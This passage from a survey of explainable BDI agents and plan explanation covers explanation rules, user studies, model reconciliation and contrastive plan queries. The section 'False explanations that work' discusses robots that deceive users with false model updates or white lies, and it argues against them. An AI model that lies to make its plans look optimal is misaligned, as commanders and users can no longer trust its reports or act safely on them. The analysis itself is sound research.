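A BDI agent's log usually contains more true reasons for an action than a user wants. The coffee agent had six reasons for getting its own staff card, and Winikoff dropped those unrelated to the foil. An older and simpler method is a fixed rule that picks one or two reasons by their position in the goal-plan tree. Maaike Harbers and her colleagues developed such rules for training programs in which people practise firefighting with simulated colleagues. Trainees learn more if they understand why these characters acted as they did, and there are few human instructors to explain it to them.

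### Rules for a virtual firefighter

Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2010), in *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, compared four rules for explaining an action. Suppose a firefighter walks to the fire truck. The first rule gives the parent goal, the one directly above the action in the tree (to fetch an explosion meter). The second gives the goal above that (to measure the danger of an explosion). The third, the enabling-belief rule, gives the condition directly above the action (the meter is in the truck). The fourth gives the next action or goal (to take the meter out).

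Twenty people who knew nothing about firefighting read a description of a house fire and a list of 16 actions by the leading firefighter. For each action, they chose the explanation that best helped them understand the job. *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* (Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, 2010) breaks down their choices by how the action relates to its parent goal.

| How the action relates to its parent goal | Parent goal | Goal above that | Enabling belief | Next action or goal |
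|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of several steps, all necessary, in any order | 25% | 16% | 50% | 9% |
| One of several options | 8% | 8% | 85% | 0% |
| A step in a fixed order | 43% | 14% | 34% | 10% |
| Necessary only under a certain condition | 2% | 2% | 97% | 0% |

Beliefs explained the firefighter's actions much better than parent goals when he had options or acted only under a condition. All the options serve the same parent goal, so the goal cannot explain why he chose one over another. The parent goal was the better explanation for steps in a fixed order, where the enabling belief is often just that the previous step is finished.

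Broekens, Harbers and colleagues (2010), in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, tested three of the rules on a pancake-making agent, a task all 30 participants knew. Each of three groups of ten rated the explanations from one rule on a scale from 1 to 5. For usefulness, explanations giving the parent goal averaged around 3 for every kind of action, and those giving the enabling belief averaged between 2.4 and 2.8. Explanations giving the next action or goal scored highest of all for steps that the cook could take in any order (3.4), and lowest for options (2.0) and steps in a fixed order (1.8). In this agent's tree, the any-order steps always prepared for a later stage of the recipe, so naming that stage told people what the preparation was for.

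None of the rules did very well. The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5 is 3, not the 2.5 that Harbers and colleagues use when they describe the best scores as above average. The rules probably fell short because each gives only one reason. When participants marked on the tree which reasons they themselves would give, they chose 1.7 on average, often a belief together with a goal. Broekens and colleagues conclude that every action seems to need at least one reason besides its parent goal.

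*Guidelines* therefore recommends giving the parent goal and the enabling belief by default, with two exceptions. When steps can be done in any order and prepare for a later stage, the agent should also give the next goal. When an action is one of several options for achieving its parent goal, the agent should replace the parent goal with the goal above it. For example, "I cycle to the shop because I want to buy ingredients" is more informative than "I cycle to the shop because I want to go to the shop". For the same reason, Winikoff's explanation function skips goals that offer a choice.

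The explanations a rule of this kind gives depend on how the programmer has drawn the tree. Two trees can produce the same behaviour but place an action under different goals, and the parent-goal rule then explains the action differently. Harbers and colleagues suggest adding background beliefs that the character always holds, so that it has something informative to cite. Citing such a belief may be good teaching, but the belief can never change what the character does, so it is hard to call the explanation a faithful account of what produced the action.

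### Goals, beliefs or both?

*Guidelines* also covers a study of eight instructors from the Royal Netherlands Navy, who played through a fire on board a ship and then explained 12 of the characters' actions. Their explanations were short, with 62 of the 88 containing one reason and the other 26 containing two. When they chose from a list instead, they mostly picked goals, as the pancake cooks had done. Harbers and colleagues think familiarity with the job may explain why these two groups favoured goals while newcomers to firefighting favoured beliefs. People can often guess a goal from the action, so a newcomer may learn more from a belief.

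But the two groups also judged different sets of actions. Seven of the newcomers' 16 actions were options or depended on a condition, while none of the instructors' actions were of either kind. Both groups judged steps in a fixed order, and for these the two goals above the action got 57 percent of the newcomers' choices and 72 percent of the instructors'. This gap is smaller than the one across all actions, so there is less of a difference for familiarity to explain.

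Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017), in *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, looked at age instead. They took a small humanoid robot, programmed to help children manage type 1 diabetes, to a holiday camp for affected families. The robot described nine things it had done with an imaginary boy called Jimmy and explained each in two ways, once by giving a belief and once by giving a goal. For example, it had told Jimmy to take dextrose when his blood sugar was too low. The belief was that Jimmy did not yet know how to correct his blood sugar, and the goal was to teach him to cope with such episodes. Nineteen children aged 8 to 11 and 19 parents marked the explanation that helped them more.

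Both groups preferred goals. The median child chose the goal for six of the nine actions and the median parent for seven, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.042). Kaptein and colleagues had expected parents to choose goals more often, because research on adult education suggests that adults particularly want to know the purpose of what they are taught. But the groups differed in more than age, since the children had diabetes themselves, while the parents were looking after a child who had it and may have listened to the robot as fellow teachers.

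The explanations people prefer do not necessarily motivate them. The doctoral thesis *Explaining Robot Behaviour* (Kaptein, 2020) describes the trial mentioned earlier, in which people followed a system's suggestions less often when it explained them. The participants were children aged 6 to 14 who used a diabetes support system for two and a half to three months. They alternated between explanations that cited beliefs and goals, explanations that cited emotions, and no explanations.

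People who must choose between a goal and a belief also can't say that they would like both. Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024), in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations*, tested this possibility on 468 people in the United Kingdom, by far the largest sample in this line of work. Each participant rated, from 1 to 7, explanations of 28 actions by a household robot. Seven explanations gave a belief, seven gave a goal, seven gave both and seven only restated the action, so the highest possible total for each type was 49.

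The median totals were 42 for explanations that gave both beliefs and goals, 38 for beliefs alone, 36 for goals alone and 20 for restatements. The difference between beliefs and goals was not significant. It was significant in a second analysis that first subtracted each person's rating of the restatements, but this lowers both totals equally and cannot change which of the two a person rated higher, so it is safer to treat them as tied. The advantage of giving both is much clearer and supports the default that Harbers and colleagues had proposed from far smaller samples. None of the explanations included a valuing, the type of reason Winikoff's participants liked most.

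### A robot that explains itself before anyone asks

All these rules are for explanations that somebody has asked for. A robot that works around people could also explain itself unprompted, but it would soon annoy them if it commented on everything. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 students and university staff when they would want a kitchen robot to explain itself and what the explanation should contain. Each participant saw a picture of the kitchen, read about household tasks in which the robot did something unexpected, and answered questions about at least three of six such situations.

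The more an action surprised people, the more likely they were to want an explanation. Each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.9 to 5.6. That interval should probably be wider, because the analysis seems to treat 120 answers from 33 people as independent. If the ratings entered the model as 1 to 5, its coefficients imply that about 42 percent of people who were not surprised at all still wanted an explanation.

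Participants also rated six explanations of each action for usefulness.

| What the explanation contained | Mean rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and a redundant later action | 4.06 |
| A long list of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| A long list of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Its overall goal | 1.59 |
| A specific action only | 1.53 |

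The low rating for goals need not contradict Kaptein's result, because the two studies used different goals. Kaptein's robot gave the goal directly above the action, while the kitchen robot gave its overall goal. Someone who has just told a robot to clean the kitchen learns little from hearing that this is its goal.

Wang and colleagues turned these findings into two algorithms, one for when to explain and one for what to say. In their example, a user asks the robot to put the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, but it drives to the dishwasher first.

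The algorithm that decides when to explain keeps, for each action $a$, a set $\mathcal{N}(a)$ of the actions the user expects next. If the robot's next action is not in the set, the robot explains it and adds it to the set. Suppose the set for "enter the kitchen" contains only "go to the table". If the robot enters the kitchen and goes to the dishwasher, it explains that action. The next time it goes from the door to the dishwasher, it says nothing.

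If the sets start out empty, the robot explains everything once. A programmer can avoid this by adding pairs in advance that obviously belong together, such as opening a door and going through it. The robot can also keep separate sets for different people, so that it explains its arrival in the kitchen to someone who did not hear the order, but not to the person who gave it.

This model of surprise is very simple because the sets record pairs of actions but not circumstances. If the robot later drives to the dishwasher when the door is already open, the user has more reason to be puzzled than before, but the robot stays silent because it has explained that pair of actions once.

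The algorithm for content starts from the plan $\pi_i$ that the robot is carrying out and the set $\mathcal{P}(\pi_i)$ of all plans above it. Every plan $\pi$ has a condition $\gamma(\pi)$ under which the robot adopts it. The algorithm collects all of these conditions:

$$\Gamma_i = \gamma(\pi_i) \;\cup \bigcup_{\pi \in \mathcal{P}(\pi_i)} \gamma(\pi).$$

Wang and colleagues' printed formula omits $\gamma(\pi_i)$, but their description includes it and the dishwasher example requires it. The algorithm then goes through the plan from the surprising action onward until it finds a step that changes a condition in $\Gamma_i$. The explanation consists of the conditions and the steps up to that point.

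Suppose the robot's current plan is to open the dishwasher, which it adopts if the door is closed. The plan has two steps, driving there and opening the door. It belongs to a larger plan for putting away a cup, which the robot adopts if there is a used cup on the table. Driving to the dishwasher changes neither condition, but opening the door changes the first, so the algorithm stops at that step. The explanation in English would be "There is a used cup on the table and the dishwasher is closed, so I am going there to open it." It leaves out the robot's later actions, which is consistent with the lower rating for explanations that included a redundant action.

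The sentence still doesn't explain why the robot did not pick up the cups on its way, which is what puzzled the user. It didn't because it cannot open the dishwasher while holding something. The questionnaire included this fact in an explanation that listed the robot's beliefs, but the algorithm would include it only if a programmer had made it a condition of one of the plans. The algorithm's explanations also get longer with every level of the tree, because it keeps the conditions of all the plans above the action. Wang and colleagues ran both algorithms on a simulated robot in Jason, the language that *AgentSpeaX* also uses, and leave tests with real robots and a wider range of users for later.

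### Letting the user steer

If a user can keep asking questions, an agent does not have to guess what puzzles them. Dennis and Oren designed rules for such a conversation in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (2021) and developed them further in a journal article with the same title (2022). They point out that a listener's questions show the explainer what to skip and where to go into detail.

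Their agents run on a minimal language called SimpleBDI. Each plan lists the beliefs it requires, the beliefs it adds or removes and, in most cases, an action. Some plans take priority over others. One trace records what the agent perceived, believed, selected and did at each moment. A second trace represents the user's mental model of the same run, which may be wrong or incomplete.

The conversation starts when one side asks why the agent did or did not do something at a certain time. The agent answers with the plan that led to the action. If the user asks why it selected that plan, the agent cites the beliefs that the plan required. If the user asks where one of those beliefs came from, the agent cites either an earlier plan that added the belief or a percept, which is information from outside the agent. The questions about that belief end at a percept because nothing in the program can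 explain it.

The user can also object that they know of no such plan, that another plan had priority, or that a belief was false at the time. A user who says a belief was false must also say which plan or percept had removed it. The conversation ends when neither side has a permitted reply left. By then, they have either found a point where their traces differ or established that they agree.

Dennis and Oren use the example of a Mars rover that receives a message asking for a sample and perceives that it is at its starting point and that the terrain is safe. It drives to a waypoint, then to the sampling site, and drills. If a user asks why it drilled, the rover cites its drilling plan, which required the belief that it was at the site. If the user asks where that belief came from, the rover cites the plan for the second leg of the drive, which added the belief along with the command to move.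 This tells the user that no sensor confirmed the rover's arrival, which the answer "I was at the site" would not have revealed.

The plan for the second leg also required safe terrain. Suppose the user objects that the terrain was no longer safe by then. The rover cites its percept from the start of the run, and the user cites a warning about loose ground that came in after the first leg. The rover's trace contains no such warning, so they have found where they disagree. Either the warning never reached the rover or the user was mistaken. A fixed rule would have had no basis for mentioning the terrain in answer to a question about drilling.

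The method demands a lot from the user, who has to express a vague doubt as a claim about a plan, a belief or a percept at a particular time. Dennis and Oren leave it to others to turn the exchanges into ordinary language, which they expect to be difficult for larger BDI languages. They also do not specify how the user should revise a mistaken view once the conversation exposes it. They support the method only with formal analysis, an implementation and worked examples, so it remains unclear whether untrained people could use it.

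The right amount of detail also depends on the user's job. In *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) use the same log to generate explanations for three groups of people. Programmers get the implementation level, which describes events in Jason, such as the agent selecting a plan, suspending a goal or failing at an action. Designers get the design level, which combines these events into changes in the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. At the domain level, end users would read about the agent's tasks in the terms they use at work.

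At each level, the program narrates the events in plain sentences, and the reader can ask for an explanation of any event. At the implementation level, the program gives the closest goal that belongs to the same intention, much like Harbers's parent-goal rule. At the design level, it gives the event's closest cause, so an action is explained by a new intention, and that intention by a new goal. The prototype covers only these two levels. The domain level needs descriptions of what users want from the agent, and Yan and colleagues have left it for future work.

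## A rescue robot that corrects its user's picture of the task

Dennis and Oren's Mars rover finds out where it disagrees with its user by talking until their accounts of the run diverge. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that uses a planner. Its plan is optimal under its own model of the task, but looks odd to a user who pictures the building or the robot differently. Going through the robot's reasoning would not help, because the user would reject its premises. The robot therefore explains the plan by correcting the user's model, which the paper calls model reconciliation. To know what to correct, the robot keeps an estimate of the user's model alongside its own.

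### When a correction is enough

Let $\mathcal{M}^R$ be the robot's model and $\mathcal{M}^H$ the user's version of it. $C(\pi, \mathcal{M})$ is the cost of a plan $\pi$ in a model $\mathcal{M}$, infinite if the plan does not reach the goal there, and $C^*_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the cost of an optimal plan in that model. The robot's plan $\pi^*$ needs an explanation when

$$C(\pi^*, \mathcal{M}^R) = C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R} \quad \text{but} \quad C(\pi^*, \mathcal{M}^H) > C^*_{\mathcal{M}^H}.$$

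The plan is the best one in the robot's model, but the user thinks either that a better plan exists or that this one will fail.

To compare the two models, the method breaks each into small statements about what is true at the start, what the goal requires, and what each action needs, changes and costs. An explanation is a set of changes to the user's statements. Each change adds a statement that the robot's model contains or deletes one that it lacks. If $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$ is the user's model after the changes, the explanation is complete when

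$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}) = C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}.$$

A complete explanation rules out every possible foil at once, because a user who accepts it can no longer find a better plan. Convincing the user that the robot's plan works isn't enough, because other mistakes in the user's model may still make a different plan look better.

Chakraborti and colleagues define four types of explanation. A model patch lists every difference between the models, so it is always complete but can be very long. A plan patch covers only the actions in the robot's plan, so it can omit the difference the user needs to know. Suppose the parcel robot takes the long corridor because the fire door is shut, while the office worker thinks the door is open. A plan patch would leave out the door because the robot's plan never uses it. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of changes that meets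 the condition above. A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest set that still meets it no matter which of the remaining differences the user discovers later.

### A robot that has to tuck in its arm

The Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To carry a block somewhere, the robot picks it up, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. A user who doesn't know this expects the robot to move without tucking its arm, and so regards the tucking as a waste of time.

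The two models differ in three statements, so the user could end up with any of eight models. The table shows the costs in each, assuming every action costs 1.

| What the user learns | Cost of the robot's plan | Cost of the cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | 4 | 4 |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | Plan fails | 4 |
| Tucking the arm lowers the torso | 4 | 3 |
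| Moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | Plan fails | 5 |
| Moving requires a tucked arm; tucking lowers the torso | 4 | 4 |
| Moving requires a lowered torso; tucking lowers the torso | 4 | 4 |
| All three | 4 | 4 |

A program finds the minimally complete explanation with A\* search, a standard method that here explores models in order of how many changes separate them from the user's model. It starts from the user's model, tries all single changes, then all pairs, and stops at the first model in which no plan is better than the robot's. For the Fetch, it stops after one change, which adds the requirement that the arm be tucked before the robot moves.

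The user may later learn that the torso has to be low. A user who doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso would expect a separate crouching action, and the robot's plan would look wrong again (the fifth row). A minimally monotonic explanation prevents this. Chakraborti and colleagues give the pair in the seventh row, and by their definition the pair in the sixth row works too. To find such an explanation, the program starts from the robot's model and looks for the largest set of statements it can safely withhold. If withholding a set makes the plan look wrong, the program can skip every larger set that contains it.

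The search is slow because it must solve a new planning problem for each model it visits. It saves some time by first trying changes to actions in the robot's plan or the best rival plan, since at least one of the missing changes must involve these actions. Even so, in two block-stacking test problems, the search took about 18 seconds when the models differed in three statements and nearly two hours when they differed in ten.

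How much an explanation shrinks depends on the task. With ten differences, minimally complete explanations contained two or three statements for stacking blocks and one or two for an exploration vehicle. In a delivery task with five differences, they contained four or five, so they were little or no shorter than a full list. A faster version replaces the search for a lowest-cost plan with three quick checks. It checks that the robot's plan works, that the plan's cost has fallen or the user's expected plan has become impossible, and that every action in the robot's plan serves a later one or the goal. In two of the delivery problems, the faster version stopped after three statements although a complete explanation needed five.

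### Explaining and judging routes on a map

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on people in an empirical study with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In their scenario, a robot searches a building after a disaster while a commander outside follows its progress on an old map. Rubble has closed some passages and collapsed walls have opened others, so the robot's best route can look absurd to the commander.

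In the first experiment, 22 people took the robot's role. Each saw 12 routes on the true map, next to a teammate's outdated map, and marked on the outdated map whatever would justify each route. Twelve participants had to convince the teammate that the route was possible and the best available. They mostly marked every difference between the maps, which amounts to a model patch. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and mostly produced minimally complete explanations.

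In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book on this line of research, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) take the result as a sign that people naturally compute such explanations. But the second group's instructions came close to defining a minimally complete explanation, so the result mainly shows that people can produce one when asked. Without the request for brevity, participants preferred to tell everything, though the maps had few differences and there was no time pressure.

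Participants were also more convinced that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added notes in their own words, and some compared the route's cost with that of a particular alternative, which isn't part of a list of corrections. Others left out corrections that the teammate could work out by watching. For example, a teammate who sees the robot drive through a supposedly blocked corridor can tell that it is clear.

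In the second experiment, 27 participants played the commander. They saw 12 maps in turn, each with a route from the robot, and decided whether the route was the best one or merely possible. They gained 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could also ask for an explanation, losing 5 points, or pass without losing any. To discourage guessing, the researchers warned participants that they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, but none of the routes was impossible. Participants' points determined a bonus of up to $10.

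Participants who asked for an explanation mostly gave the correct answer. This is better evidence than a satisfaction rating, since they had to check the plan themselves. But after a complete explanation of the robot's best route, the correct answer was always that the route was the best, so a person who simply trusted the robot would have done well. The results for plan patches are more informative, because on four or five of the maps (the paper gives both numbers) a patch could show only that the route was possible, and participants recognised this too. Everyone could ask for explanations, so the study does not show how people would have done without them.

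Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that they trusted the robot more. As in Winikoff's experiment, the agent never did anything wrong, so the added trust did no harm.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still refers to studies with maps when it calls model reconciliation a natural and effective way to explain plans. Users in those studies did understand the corrections, but a map is an easy case. People can easily see how a blocked passage changes a route, whereas a new precondition, like the one in the Fetch example, may affect a plan in ways that are much harder to follow.

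### Doing what the user expects

A robot can also avoid explaining itself by choosing an explicable plan, one that is close to optimal in the user's model and still feasible in its own. Such a plan may be inefficient, and sometimes none exists. In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues, a rescue robot's best route depends on one passage being blocked and another being clear, and the commander knows neither fact. The robot can report both facts and take that route, or it can clear the rubble from a third passage, which is slow but makes sense on the commander's map.

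Balanced plans fall between these extremes. The robot looks for the plan that takes the least combined effort to carry out and explain, so it may take a somewhat longer route that requires one correction instead of two. The commander experiment included all three kinds of plan.

| Plan | Times shown | Mean number of facts explained | Mean cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the robot's model, with a minimal explanation | 124 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
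| Balanced | 25 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable | 40 | None | 16 |

Avoiding two or three corrections thus nearly tripled the plan's cost. The exact ratio means little because not every map offered all three kinds of plan, so the averages partly compare different maps. Whether avoiding corrections is worthwhile depends on the situation. It may be better for the robot to travel a few extra metres than to interrupt a busy commander, but not if the detour leads through a burning building.

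How much the robot should explain also depends on the user. Some participants asked for explanations almost by habit and others rarely did, so Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that the robot should learn how much weight to give to explaining for each person. Planning with explanations in mind was at first too slow to be practical, because the robot had to search through models as well as plans. Chakraborti and colleagues report in their 2020 survey that a later formulation makes such planning computationally no harder than ordinary planning.

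### When the robot does not know what the user believes

All of this requires a model of the user. The researchers knew it in the experiments because they had drawn the map themselves, but outside the laboratory somebody has to obtain it. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that watching how users act is not enough, because this reveals what people believe about their own abilities, not what they believe about the robot's.

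One remedy is to represent the uncertainty by marking some statements in the user's model as merely possible. With $k$ such statements, there are $2^k$ models the user might have, and the robot looks for a single explanation that works in all of them. Checking every model would take too long, but checking two extremes is enough. The easiest model settles every doubtful statement in the way that makes plans easier, and the hardest settles each the other way. If the robot's plan is optimal in the easiest model and also works in the hardest, it is optimal in all of them. It works in every model because it works in the hardest, and no other plan can be better because any plan that works in one of the models also works in the easiest.

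Such an explanation can tell people things they already know. In an example with four doubtful statements, and so 16 possible models, the robot gives the commander three corrections, but the commander needed only two. The robot can avoid this by asking first. If the commander says they know a certain path has collapsed, the robot's plan may make sense to them without further explanation. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) represents the user's knowledge with probabilities, on the grounds that a definite guess about what somebody believes is more likely to be wrong.

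Another remedy needs no model of the user's beliefs. Researchers ask people which steps of a plan make sense to them after hearing certain facts, and train a program to predict the answers. The robot then looks for sets of facts that the program predicts will make every step make sense, and gives the user the one that is easiest to convey. This only works if the eventual users resemble the people who were asked. The method also checks whether the listener will be satisfied rather than whether the plan is the best one in the updated model, and satisfied listeners can be mistaken, as the participants in the Ms. Pacman study were.

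### When the user cannot find the best plan

The completeness condition assumes that the user is a perfect planner. A person with the right model is expected to see that the robot's plan is the best one, and a person whose own model already makes the plan optimal is expected to need no explanation. The commander experiment contradicts the second assumption. In about a third of the cases where the robot's route was already the best one on the participant's map, participants still asked for an explanation, even though asking lowered their score. The scoring made people cautious, but Chakraborti and colleagues also take this as a sign of how hard it is for people to compare routes. Sreedharan and colleagues concede that nobody can yet model human reasoning accurately enough to predict how much work an explanation will give the user.

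Their main response is abstraction, which means leaving facts out of the model. The robot assumes that the user's model is like its own but lacks certain facts, and waits for the user to name a foil. Removing a fact from a model removes the obstacles that involve it, so every plan that works in the full model also works in the simplified one. If the user's foil would fail in reality, the robot has to restore only the facts that make it fail. Suppose the parcel robot's short route is impossible because the fire door is shut and no porter is on duty. When the user asks why it did not go that way, the robot adds only those two facts to a bare floor plan.

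This addresses both problems, since the robot also learns something about the user's beliefs from the foil. It works best for impossible foils. If a foil is possible but has a higher cost, the user still has to compare costs, and a finished alternative plan, the approach described in the next section, may be more helpful. The method also assumes that the user is missing facts but has no false beliefs. If the user does have false beliefs, the robot can still refute the foil, but it may have to answer further questions about why its own plan works. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) attempts to explain in general logical terms how contrastive questions relate to such updates of a user's knowledge.

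The size of an explanation is only a rough measure of the effort it requires. The 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues cites a study by Zahedi and colleagues in which people valued some corrections more than others, although the theory treated them as equivalent. The search can account for this by giving each correction its own weight, but someone has to determine the weights.

### When the robot is the one in error

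In the original method, every correction moves the user towards the robot's model. If the fire door is propped open and only the robot has failed to notice, it will tell the office worker that the door is shut. Sreedharan and colleagues describe how RADAR, a planning assistant for fire commanders, avoids this problem. Its plan alerts the fire chief before sending out either rescuers or large engines. When the commander asks why, RADAR gives two preconditions that seem to be missing from the commander's model. The commander accepts the rule about rescuers but rejects the one about engines, so RADAR changes its own model and plans again.

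Recent work uses large language models to make this exchange more conversational. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that neither side starts with a complete model. The person can interrupt by speaking, and the robot can interrupt when the person does something it did not expect. A language model then identifies which facts each side lacks. When the robot supplies a fact, it asks the person to repeat it to check that they understood. Moorman and colleagues propose to test this by having people prepare a dinner party with a robot and counting, after each exchange, how many facts still differ between the two models. They have not reported results.

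*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) stays closer to the original idea. Its robot also estimates what the user expects of it and chooses what to say about its plan so as to narrow the gap between that expectation and its actual model.

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a working system for a robot arm on a wheelchair, which helps people with severe motor impairments. The robot stores no model of the user. It infers the disagreement from the question. If the user asks why it cannot grasp the greenish cup, a language model extracts the action and the object and then searches the robot's data in four steps:

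1. It checks whether the robot knows this kind of object at all.
2. It checks whether the action is in fact possible right now, in which case the user is mistaken.
3. It checks whether the robot has located such an object in the room.
4. It checks whether the action lacks a precondition, such as an open microwave door. If not, the robot was never trained to do it.

The user can contradict the answer. If the robot has overlooked a cup, a model that interprets images searches the camera picture for it and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If this fails, the robot adds the cup on the user's word, just as it accepts the user's claim that a microwave is open. This is sensible when the user can see the kitchen better than the robot can, but the robot now adopts the user's mistakes, which is the opposite of the original method's weakness.

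Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, three times each. It correctly explained that an object was missing from the robot's data in all cases, and it named the missing precondition in 79 percent. Many of the errors came from odd labels, such as a kitchen cabinet stored under the name of an IKEA product, and a short dictionary raised the figure to 92 percent. Its suggestions for recovering from a failure were right in 78 percent of cases. The same language model did considerably worse when given only the camera image, presumably because a picture of a kitchen does not show what the robot has failed to register. One of the researchers and the language model graded the answers, and no users took part. The system also has a simpler task than the original method, because it explains why an action is unavailable and not why a whole plan is the best one.

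### False explanations that work

The completeness condition applies only to the user's updated model and does not require the update to be true. That requirement comes from a separate rule that every change must agree with the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues noted in 2017 that a robot without this rule could deceive people. The same search would then look for the false statement that makes the plan look best.

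*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) gives an example from the rescue scenario. A teammate wonders why somebody is taking a winding route when the old map shows a direct one through a door on the left. Rubble blocks the direct route and its alternatives in several places, and the true explanation has to mention every blockage. Saying that the door is blocked would be quicker and would make the winding route look optimal, but it is false. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) mentions a personal assistant that could tell white lies to make its owner eat healthily.

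The argument for such lies is that they save time and effort when these are scarce. According to Sreedharan and colleagues, user studies found that ordinary people were open to the idea if the lie was guaranteed to benefit the team. But a robot can rarely guarantee this, because its sensors may be faulty or it may have overlooked something. Sreedharan and colleagues expect people to forgive an honest mistake more easily than a lie that went wrong. A lie can do harm even when the robot is right about the route. A commander who believes the door is blocked may not send a second team through it, or may send people to clear it.

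Lying is no easier to compute than telling the truth, because a search that may change anything in the user's model has far more models to consider than one that may only move it towards the truth. The advantage of a lie is that the listener has less to take in, but there are honest ways to save that effort. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards of truthfulness, recommends adding caveats to simplified statements and declining to comment where the truth would be harmful, with carefully monitored exceptions. The robot could say that rubble blocks the direct way in several places and offer to list them, which is nearly as short as the lie.

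Even if all its statements are true, a minimally complete explanation leaves the user with every false belief that does not affect the current plan, and sometimes it relies on one. The Fetch user who has learned only that the arm must be tucked still thinks that tucking it does not move the torso. This hardly matters while the robot is driving itself, but if the user takes over the controls and raises the torso again before moving, the robot may fall over.

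## A planner that answers "why this rather than that?" with an alternative plan

Model reconciliation needs an estimate of what the user believes. A planner doesn't need one if it starts from the user's question, so Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, first collected the questions people ask about plans. They showed 15 people with no background in planning three animated plans: a family crossing a river by boat, trucks and aeroplanes delivering six packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. Participants rewatched each animation until they had no more questions. They wrote down 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions, 6 "what" and 5 "how".

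| Question about the plan | Times asked | What an alternative plan must do |
|---|---|---|
| Why is action A in it? | 75 | Leave A out |
| Why A at this point and not B? | 35 | Do B at this point |
| Why is A not in it? | 17 | Include A |
| Why A at this time? (three variants) | 14 | Do A earlier, later or within a given period |
| Why A before B, or after it? | 10 | Reverse the order |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 | |

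Krarup and colleagues count 151 of the questions, or 90 percent, as contrastive questions about the plan. The share is high partly because they treat asking why an action is in the plan as comparing the plan with one that lacks the action, so almost any "why" question about an action qualifies. Participants compared the action with a different one they had expected in only 35 questions. The instructions for the second and third animations also restricted participants to questions about the plan's actions and decisions. But "why" questions were just as dominant for the first animation (65 of 67), which had no such restriction.

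### From a question to a second plan

The user first chooses one of these forms of question from a menu and fills in the actions, which gives the program a constraint $\phi$. The program adds $\phi$ to the planning model $\Pi$, and the planner solves the restricted model, written $\Pi \times \phi$. Every plan for the restricted model is also a plan for $\Pi$ that satisfies $\phi$. The user then sees the two plans side by side with their costs, and colours mark the actions that are new, missing or rescheduled.

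In the main example, two robots called Tom and Jerry work in a warehouse with six shelves in a ring. One pallet has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and another from shelf 6 to shelf 1. Each shelf has room for only one robot. A robot must set up a shelf before a pallet can go there, and it cannot do this while carrying a pallet. In the planner's 20-minute solution, Tom sets up both shelves and drives out of the way, while Jerry delivers both pallets. Early on, Tom is at shelf 6, next to the second pallet, so a user may ask why Tom doesn't load it.

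A planning model has no direct way to say "use this action", but it does have goals. The program therefore gives the loading action one extra effect, a fact recording which robot has loaded which pallet at which shelf, and adds the fact the user asked for to the goal $G$:

$$\mathit{Eff}^+(\text{load}') = \mathit{Eff}^+(\text{load}) \cup \{\text{has-done-load}\},$$

$$G' = G \cup \{\text{has-done-load}(\text{Tom}, \text{pallet 2}, \text{shelf 6})\}.$$

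To force an action into the plan, the program adds a fact to the goal that only this action can make true, so every plan that reaches the new goal contains the action. To forbid an action, the program adds a "not done" fact that is true at the start and that the goal requires. The action deletes this fact, and nothing restores it.

In the new plan, Tom sets up both shelves, returns to shelf 6 for the second pallet and takes it to shelf 1. Jerry waits at shelf 5 for 11 minutes until shelf 6 is free, then delivers the first pallet. The whole job takes 23.5 minutes, so the answer to the user's question is that having Tom load the pallet would take three and a half minutes longer.

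The answer is very different if the user asks why Tom set up shelf 6 at that moment instead of loading the pallet. The program then keeps the plan up to that point, inserts the loading and replans the rest. There is no solution, because both robots are carrying pallets, no shelf is ready and neither robot can set one up. A user who asks why Tom didn't take the pallet while it was there could mean this question or the earlier one.

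The planner can also satisfy a constraint without addressing the user's question. When a user asks why Tom did not set up shelf 4, it produces a 23-minute plan in which Tom sets up the shelf for no purpose and then carries on as before. Krarup and colleagues tried a stricter encoding that requires the action to contribute to a goal. The planner then produced a 29-minute plan in which Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and picked it up again.

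### How long an answer takes and how far to trust it

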